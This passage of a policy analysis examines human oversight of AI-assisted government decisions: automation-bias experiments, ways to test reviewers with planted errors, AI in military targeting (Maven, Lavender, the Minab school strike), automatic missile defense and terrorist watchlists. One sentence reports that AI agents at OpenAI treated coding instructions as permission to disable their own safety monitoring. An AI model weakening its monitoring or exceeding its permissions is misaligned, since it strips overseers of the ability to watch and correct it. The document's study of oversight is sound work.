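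Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, or 30 a day. If officers properly checked a random 96 and caught every error among them, they would find about five, and the other 25 innocent applicants would be refused. Even this is optimistic, because people who check a machine's work miss some errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an early large experiment on national security, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change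 the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. A little knowledge seemed to make people more willing to defer. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the AI's influence rather than the harm it did.

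Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The second pair is more relevant to an agency that wants to know what happens when its system is wrong.

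This result is encouraging. The cadets' training may partly explain it, although the comparison cannot prove that. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. But matching a wing shape to a picture is much easier than judging an intelligence file, so an agency should not assume that its own staff would accept only 8% of errors.

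Research on language models is less reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received only sound advice. Because the first group also received sound advice on the other three cases, the drop on the flawed ones was probably larger than the gap between the averages. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group used the advice.

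Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

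Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. When they were hurried, that rate stayed about the same, but their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that giving reviewers more time would not be enough to stop them from deferring to AI.

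The design of the task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check supposed AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Many government systems probably create the same problem by requiring a written reason for disagreeing but only a click for agreeing. An agency could require a short reason for both.

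Not every study finds automation bias. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others paid online workers who had no stake in the task. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients in which researchers could not tell the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors do not seem to have been copying its assessments.

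The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the problem appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, which fits these mixed results. For security work, the most important factor is probably how hard the answer is to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Officials who review threat assessments often work with secret or fragmentary reports and may never learn whether they were right. Their professional stake in the result should help, but in other respects their work resembles the radiologists' more than the cadets'.

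### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct information from computers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. More suspicion of the computer would therefore not have saved the people on board.

The experiments are weaker evidence of this than they first seem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but those figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which the design would have given them AI advice (about 520). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

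Medical trials provide better evidence. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. They found no statistically significant improvement, although the model, GPT-4, performed strongly alone, according to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). The physicians apparently did not use some of the model's good advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarized there, AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians using it were not clearly better than the AI alone.

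A review process that only makes officials more suspicious could lead to worse decisions. Officials need to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and an agency has to test whether they can.

### What to measure

In a policy brief on the European Union's AI rules, Walter (2023) argued that human oversight needs testing and that nobody should rely on it where tests show it fails to prevent harm. The same principle would suit American agencies. Four measures are practical, and the last is the most informative.

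**Time per item** is the easiest measure to record, and disputed reports of very short target reviews in Gaza have made it the most familiar. An average can hide rushed reviews. One of the visa officers, with 120 files and 480 minutes, might check 15 files properly and spend one minute on each of the other 105, and the average would still be four minutes. An agency should therefore count the reviews that were too short for a proper check. Very short reviews are strong evidence that nobody checked, but long ones are little proof that someone did, since an officer may leave a file open during lunch.

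**Access to the underlying evidence** means that reviewers can open the original records and a log shows whether they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model after researchers planted plausible falsehoods in its answers. Participants with the lowest reliance on the model read the task carefully and went through the material in detail, while those with the highest reliance often copied whole paragraphs. The study was small, but it suggests that logs of what reviewers open can provide some evidence of how they think.

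The model's explanation does not count as underlying evidence. An officer who reads the model's summary of an intelligence report still depends on the model, and explanations do not reliably help people spot the model's errors.

The figure an agency is most likely to quote is its **override rate**, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It is also the easiest to misread, because good and bad review can produce the same rate. Suppose two offices each override 2% of recommendations. In the first, the model is wrong 2% of the time and the officers catch every error. In the second, the model is wrong 20% of the time and the officers catch only one error in ten.

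A high override rate can also mislead, because reviewers may reject good advice as often as bad. Researchers at the European Commission studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals rejected the advice in 45% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. If a manager set a target for overrides, reviewers would presumably meet it, but nobody would know whether they had overridden the right cases.

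**Detection of planted errors** directly tests whether officials still make the decision. The agency inserts recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many of them the reviewers reject. Airport security already uses a version of this test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. For the visa system, a planted file might match an applicant to a suspect with the same name but a different birth date. A proper check should reveal the error, and the agency must remove the file before anyone acts on it.

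The agency should also track how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It also needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 150 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 81%. Even reviewers who catch all 20 of 20 could plausibly have a true miss rate of about one error in seven.

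Planted errors become more useful as a model improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people miss more errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who have seen the system be right for months therefore need the test most. The agency should keep planted errors fairly rare, because reviewers who expect one in every ten files will be more alert than usual.

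Testing with planted errors would leave two gaps. Reviewers see only what the system flags, so even a perfect score would not show whether the system missed dangerous applicants. To find those, officials would have to check a random sample of people it did not flag. Planted errors also test only whether officers notice a mistake, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion on their own. For a sample of cases, the agency could have officers record their own judgment before they see the model's, as in the aircraft experiment. The agency would then know how often officers change their minds after seeing the model's judgment, and in which direction.

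The people who run these tests should have no stake in the results. A vendor that chose the planted errors could choose easy ones, and a manager whose program depended on the results might do the same. The logs also need protection from the AI. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

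OFPP set no pass mark, so an agency has to choose one, preferably before it sees the results. A reasonable minimum is that officers who have the model's recommendation catch at least as many errors as officers who see only the evidence. If they catch fewer, the recommendation is weakening their judgment. If nearly everyone on a team misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the workload or the screen than the individuals, and punishing them would not fix it.

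The policy letter requires an agency to act promptly to correct the problem when it finds that a contractor has taken over reserved work. The agency may regain control by assigning more employees with relevant expertise to oversee the contractor. If that fails, it has to bring the work in-house, and it may need to end that part of the contract or decline to extend it. Contract terms written in advance make this easier, and Appendix C of the letter has good examples. If the model had displaced the officers' judgment, the State Department would also have to reduce the number of recommendations, hire more officers, or stop refusing visa applications that nobody has properly checked.

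## Choosing targets for military force

Only an official may order an attack, but the order comes late in a long process. If a commander sees 40 proposed targets, each labeled a missile depot, the commander's choice depends heavily on where the labels came from.

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. Splitting these into nine smaller steps shows more clearly where AI is used. The steps may take weeks for an airbase but only minutes for a truck that appears during an operation, which leaves much less time to question a model's output.

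### From objectives to a nominated target

The targeting cycle starts when a commander sets the objective. A commander who wants to stop an enemy's missile attacks might choose to hit launchers but spare the factories because civilians work there. AI can draft options and simulate the enemy's response, but setting the objective is the commander's job. Staff officers should also control how a planning model weighs objectives against each other, since that weighting affects every later step.

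Next, the military has to find possible targets. This was the original purpose of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts at that time typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Computer vision models can now scan the video and alert an analyst when an object of interest appears. Other models compare satellite images over time and flag changes, such as trucks arriving at a disused building, though they may mistake ordinary variation for a threat.

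Companies usually train these models, and either their engineers or military staff set the confidence level at which a model raises an alert. The alert is advice, but choosing that level involves discretion, so an officer should do it, as with the threshold for visa refusals.

Identification means deciding whether a truck belongs to the enemy, or whether a phone's owner is a member of an armed group. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, illustrates this with an invented man called Christo. Software scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, based on his social media posts, his contacts and his trips near a base. It classifies everyone who scores seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the result. Airwars says that advanced militaries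 already use the technology in the story.

A company may supply such scores, but an official has to choose the cutoff. In July 2026, three House members introduced a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That check would help most at the identification step, if the second source were independent. For example, an analyst who relied on the same machine translation as the model would add little.

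Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack, before a commander approves or rejects it. AI can assemble the file on a proposed target and rank it against others. Legally this is advice, and a contractor could probably draft the file under close supervision. But the ranking also affects which targets the commander considers, since a commander is unlikely to read to the bottom of a list of 500. An officer should therefore sign each nomination and know how the software ordered the list.

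### From the choice of weapon to the assessment

Planners then match a weapon to the target. Militaries have long used software to estimate what a particular bomb would do to a particular building, and AI can add information about which aircraft are nearby and which munitions are running low. These calculations are advice, but choosing the weapon takes discretion when the options differ in cost and danger to bystanders. If a vendor's default setting sorted options by price, a cheap unguided bomb could appear above a precise one even though no officer had decided that the saving was worth the added danger.

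An estimate of civilian harm combines a prediction of the attack's physical effects with a count of the people nearby. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes weighing civilian harm among the life-and-death decisions that militaries are bringing AI into. A model could help with the count, but its assumptions need checking. For example, a model that inferred a building's occupants from their phones would miss young children, most of whom don't carry one. The resulting number is advice to the commander, whose job is to decide how many deaths the attack would justify.

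Approving a target is also an act of command, and the approving officer needs to see the evidence and how old it is. A vendor's engineers may build the approval screen, and staff can configure it to show either the original images or only a label and a green light. The screen's design therefore affects whether the officer can make a real decision.

A crew or a guided weapon usually attacks a target that someone has already picked and approved, but some weapons can also find their own. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, in which AI guided a group of drones that their operators could not control at all. The Russians had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, which they had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them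 all. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. People made that decision before launch, and nobody could revise it when civilians came into view.

Last, the military assesses what it hit and decides whether to strike again. AI can advise by comparing images from before and after the strike, but another strike is a new attack and needs its own approval. An overhead image may show a collapsed roof but not the people under it. The assessment also produces evidence of how often a system is wrong, so the company that sold the system should not evaluate it.

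### What the law of war requires

The law of war gives attackers three main duties, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Applying it is partly a matter of fact, and a model may well recognize a rifle more reliably than a tired soldier. But a farmer may own a rifle, a fighter who is surrendering may not be attacked, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking a direct part in it. Whether someone is a lawful target therefore depends on what people are doing and why. Under the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, so somebody has to decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

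Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose destroying a radar would protect aircraft for one night but probably kill three people who live next door. A model could estimate both effects, but weighing one against the other is a value judgment. The military advantage also depends on the commander's plans, which may have changed that morning.

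The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. An officer who could wait an hour for more drone footage has to decide whether the delay is acceptable, which it usually is when the target is a building.

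The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, took a more favorable view of weapons that choose their own targets. It judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war, provided that a human commander or operator has authorized their use. This is persuasive for weapons used in narrow conditions, but it still relies on a person's judgment before the weapon chooses a target. A commander can foresee most of what may happen when authorizing attacks on tanks at one airfield for the next hour, but not when authorizing them across a whole country for a month.

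### Maven and the 2026 campaign in Iran

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting platform. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen, and staff can use it to take a target from detection to strike. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes decision support systems as tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for military decision-makers. Google worked on the early project but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Palantir now supplies the platform, and other companies provide models, computing and imagery.

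Anthropic is reportedly one of those companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The public does not know which tasks Claude performed. Summarizing intelligence reports would be ordinary support work, but ranking people or buildings for attack would be much closer to the reserved decision.

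In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also reported more than 50,000 users. These figures measure speed and scale, not accuracy. It is also unclear what takes seconds, because Stanley separately said that synchronizing targeting in the region takes hours, down from weeks. An officer can find a target's coordinates in seconds without harm, but it is hard to see what an officer could check before approving an attack that quickly.

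The number of targets alone does not show that officials had stopped deciding. The 13,000 targets averaged about 170 a day over the 76 days up to Stanley's testimony. If each needed ten hours of work by analysts, lawyers and commanders, about 210 people working eight-hour days could have handled them. A large military headquarters could supply that many people, though the opening days were probably far busier than average.

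Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters for the region, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the war, panelist Steven Feldstein said that the scale of AI targeting under Maven set it apart. Both statements can be true, but if NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* is accurate, most of those leaders knew too little to assess them.

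Stanley credited much of Maven's success to engineers who work alongside troops, study how they operate and build tools based on what they learn. This is probably a good way to make useful software, but it can also let a design choice reach a targeting screen within days without any commander's approval. Where the engineers work for a vendor, the military should record each change that affects which targets appear, and a named officer should accept it.

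There is little evidence that Maven protects civilians, though supporters of AI targeting often argue that the technology will spare them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm there rose after the military introduced it, but the rise may have had other causes, since the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

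### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Many people immediately suspected that AI had chosen the target.

Investigators have established much more about who was responsible for the school strike than about the role of AI. The American military's preliminary findings were that the United States carried out the attack, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had acted recklessly before the strike, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission found grounds to believe that the United States had committed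 war crimes in Iran, but it cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). No investigation is publicly known to have found that a model selected the school.

The explanations of how it happened come from anonymous sources:

- Two people told Reuters that the military may have used outdated targeting data, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*.
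- One source said that the building was an approved target, listed as a factory, in a March account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
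- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported.

These accounts are fairly consistent, but they are still allegations, and some of the people making them may want to protect the technology or their colleagues.

The public still does not know whether Maven ranked the school among its targets, whether Claude processed any of the intelligence, or whether the officer who approved the strike saw the warnings. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had released no results by July, when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays in the intelligence review.

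If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was old and people overrode it, so automation bias would not explain the error. The speed of the campaign could still have contributed, since staff who must prepare hundreds of targets have a reason to skip a recheck. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American forces had improved their safeguards in recent years. They used several sources of intelligence, had teams to advise on nearby civilians, and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike, and any of these steps might have revealed a school.

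Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict obliges the military to learn from the strike and reform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. An automated check for stale intelligence is a sensible use of AI, but the platform reportedly had one already. The check would be more effective if it blocked a strike until a named officer had rechecked the site or recorded a reason for going ahead.

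### Whether human approval is enough

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that AI is playing a larger role in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves less time for anyone to intervene. The concern covered software that advises commanders as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

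This was very probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but does not write legislation. The hearing's five witnesses included Feldstein, representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and an ethicist from the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving Pentagon official or came from an AI vendor, so the hearing is better evidence of the argument than of how targeting cells work.

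Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had told NOTUS he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. Even if a person approves each strike, that person may not have time to check whether the recommendation is sound, which was the witnesses' concern. The Pentagon could help settle the matter by giving Congress its review times, its rejection rates and the results of tests with planted errors.

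### Lavender and the Gospel

The commission's hearing record includes the best-known account of people approving targets without exercising judgment, Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's article in +972 Magazine, *"Lavender": The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024). Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the military used a system called Lavender to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

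The officers also said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90% accurate. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the suspect was a man. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. Another system alerted the military when a suspect had gone home.

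If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Both results need caution because the list changed as the military moved the threshold, a marked person was not necessarily attacked, and the error rate came from an early sample that no outsider has examined.

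The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year before. Press accounts link this system to the Gospel. Nobody seems to have published claims about the Gospel's error rate or review time like those made about Lavender.

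The Israeli military denied the central claims about Lavender. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that the software is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The two accounts differ less about the software than they seem to, since a database that combined many sources could also produce a rating. They conflict on whether analysts actually verified the targets. The similar accounts from six insiders are substantial evidence, but determining how typical the 20-second reviews were would require the logs.

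Israeli military intelligence units reportedly developed both systems, although the military also buys commercial computing services. If the officers' account is accurate, officials let a model determine who was a militant without delegating that decision to a vendor, so no company's profit motive explains it. An American agency could do the same with a model it built itself without breaking the ban on contracts for governmental work.

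Military officers, not a model or a vendor, apparently set the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, a value judgment that many lawyers would call unlawful. Keeping such a decision with officials means somebody can answer for it, but officials can still decide badly.

### Automatic defense against missiles

Requiring an official to judge every use of force could be fatal to a ship under missile attack. A missile that flies at 700 meters per second and comes into view 20 kilometers away arrives in under 30 seconds, and several may arrive together. Navies therefore have guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically once a commander has turned on that mode. Some land-based systems can do the same. If these systems are acceptable, a general ban on delegating the use of force to a model is too broad.

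The American Patriot air defense system shows the value and the danger of automation. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and a Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that they had probably destroyed every one. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The plane's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. Two days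 later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his plane, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre explains that the crew had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado. When an officer ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired because it was still in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board's task force found that operators had been taught to trust the software, and it recommended more human involvement and control.

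These deaths are a reason to restrict automatic defense but not to abandon it. If the crews had examined every radar track at length, some of the nine missiles might have landed on troops. The deaths resulted largely from decisions that people could have made better in advance, with more time. Officers could have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq had and made sure that readying a launcher would not also fire it.

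Automatic defense is acceptable because a commander makes the main judgment beforehand. The commander knows that the system will fire only at objects on an attacking course, in a limited area, for as long as the threat lasts. Few civilians are likely to be in the way, and there is no time for a more careful decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly distinguishes bounded air defense from the wider use of modern AI, and exempts time-critical defense from the minimum decision time it proposes for other uses of force.

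The case for the exception weakens as these conditions disappear. The area is no longer safe near a civilian air route, such as the one over the Persian Gulf where a US warship shot down an airliner in 1988. A system that traced an incoming rocket to its launch point and automatically fired back might hit a place where people live, and an officer would usually have time to check first. Vendors may build automatic defenses, but they should not choose what counts as a threat, since the Tornado's crew died partly because of that choice.

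### Findings for each step

The table treats vendors and models separately. Identification is the hardest step to classify. A model could reasonably label a tank on a battlefield without a person studying every image. But it would be indefensible to let a model decide without such review that a particular man belongs to an armed group, because the evidence is indirect and an error may kill his family too.

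| Step | Kind of act | What a vendor may do | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Command | Explain the planning software | Draft options |
| Detection | Advice; discretion in the settings | Build the detector, with sensitivity set by an officer | Raise alerts, if staff also sample what it ignores |
| Identification | Advice; discretion in the cutoff | Supply scores but not choose the cutoff | Label military equipment; for people, only point to evidence that an official then checks |
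| Target nomination | Advice that can displace the decision | Help draft files under supervision | Rank files by criteria an officer has approved |
| Choice of weapon | Advice, then discretion | Supply the calculations | Compare likely effects, without weighing cost against lives |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Advice on the number; command on the limit | Supply a tested method | Estimate the number but not set the limit |
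| Approval | Command | Nothing | Block a strike for lack of evidence, but never approve one |
| Strike | Command | Maintain equipment outside combat | Guide a weapon to an approved target, or defend automatically within a commander's limits |
| Assessment | Advice; command if it leads to another strike | Supply tools but not grade its own product | Compare images, with an official deciding what happened |

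## Putting people on watchlists

The United States government can put someone on its terrorist watchlist without a charge, a trial or a warning. Officials can reverse a listing, unlike an air strike, but a mistake may last for years because the person it harms usually cannot see it. Such mistakes happened long before agencies used modern AI. A model that searches millions of people for a few threats could wrongly flag many more people, even if it is very accurate.

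### How a name gets on the list

The watchlist's formal name is the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs and which used to be the Terrorist Screening Center, maintains it. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, a name passes through four steps:

1. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates the person.
2. The National Counterterrorism Center reviews nominations that involve international terrorism. For purely domestic terrorism, only the FBI investigates and nominates.
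3. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision to accept or reject the nomination.
4. The center exports accepted records to agencies that screen travelers, issue visas, grant security clearances or check gun buyers.

The pool of possible nominees is large. The National Counterterrorism Center's own database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

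The usual standard for listing is reasonable suspicion that a person has engaged in terrorism, is preparing or aiding it, or intends to. This standard is far lower than a criminal court's. In government guidance leaked in 2014, nominators were told to rely on specific information and rational inferences from it. They needed more than a hunch but did not need concrete facts. The consequences depend on which part of the list a person is on.

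| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and pose a threat of violent terrorism | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | People who meet the standard; the Selectee List has further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
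| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the No Fly or Selectee Lists | For permanent residents, refusal of entry or citizenship |
| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to someone suspected | Loss of fast-track screening; closer immigration checks |

Local police use the list too. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) explains that when an officer checks a driver's name at a traffic stop and gets a possible match, the system displays an instruction to call the center, which determines whether the driver is the person on the list.

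Published counts of the U.S. terrorism watchlist differ. CBS put the number at about 2 million people, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted more than one million, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board's count is probably more reliable because the board had official access. A bill that Representative Joaquin Castro introduced in December 2025 would require the FBI to report to Congress every year on the Americans listed, according to congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act*.

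Officials can also enlarge the category without learning anything new about anyone. Giaritelli (2026) reported in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* that border officers were on course for 12,292 encounters with known or suspected terrorists in 2026. That was 16 times as many as before, mainly because the government had designated drug cartels as terrorist groups.

The best-known figure for rejected nominations is an old one, from a 2014 court filing. The government reported that it had rejected about 1% of the roughly 469,000 nominations made in fiscal year 2013. Like a low override rate, this could mean either that the nominations were made carefully or that reviewers didn't check them closely.

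### Three lawsuits

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to board a flight in San Francisco in January 2005. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her on it by mistake when filling out a form. He was supposed to tick the lists on which she did not belong, but he ticked the ones on which she did.

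The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath. In January 2014 a federal judge in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* held that the government had violated her right to due process and ordered it to correct every record containing the error. Officials had taken her off the No Fly List soon after her arrest, but the original entry had spread to other agencies' databases, and she had lost her visa. The trial revealed that officials later relisted her under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard, although the government conceded that she posed no threat.

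In *Elhady v. Kable*, a group of American citizens challenged the list as a whole, describing repeated searches, handcuffing and hours of detention at borders and airports. In 2019 a federal judge in Virginia ruled in their favor, finding a high risk of error and no adequate way to contest a listing. The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2021, holding that delays and searches while traveling did not deprive the plaintiffs of a liberty protected by the Constitution's due process guarantee. The court also held that they had not shown the kind of reputational damage that would support their claim, since the government does not publish the list.

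Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned while in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. He said FBI agents offered to take him off if he would inform on members of his mosque in Oregon. The government removed him in 2016, after he had sued, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same conduct. The Court did not decide whether listing him had been lawful.

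Ibrahim's case is the most useful for judging AI. It took almost nine years and a lawsuit to find the cause of a mistake that someone made in seconds and without any bad motive. If a model had produced the entry, there might have been no agent to question.

### Redress when the evidence is secret

The government's general policy is not to confirm or deny that someone is on the list, because an answer might reveal its sources or alert a real suspect. These are serious concerns, but the policy leaves innocent people unable to point out even a simple mistake, such as a wrong date of birth.

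A traveler can complain to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which passes cases involving the watchlist to the Threat Screening Center. After a federal judge in Oregon found the earlier procedure unconstitutional in 2014, the government began to tell Americans barred from flying whether they were on the No Fly List and, where possible, why. GAO found that only nine Americans asked for this information between December 2021 and September 2023. By the end of that period, one had moved to a lower list and eight were still waiting.

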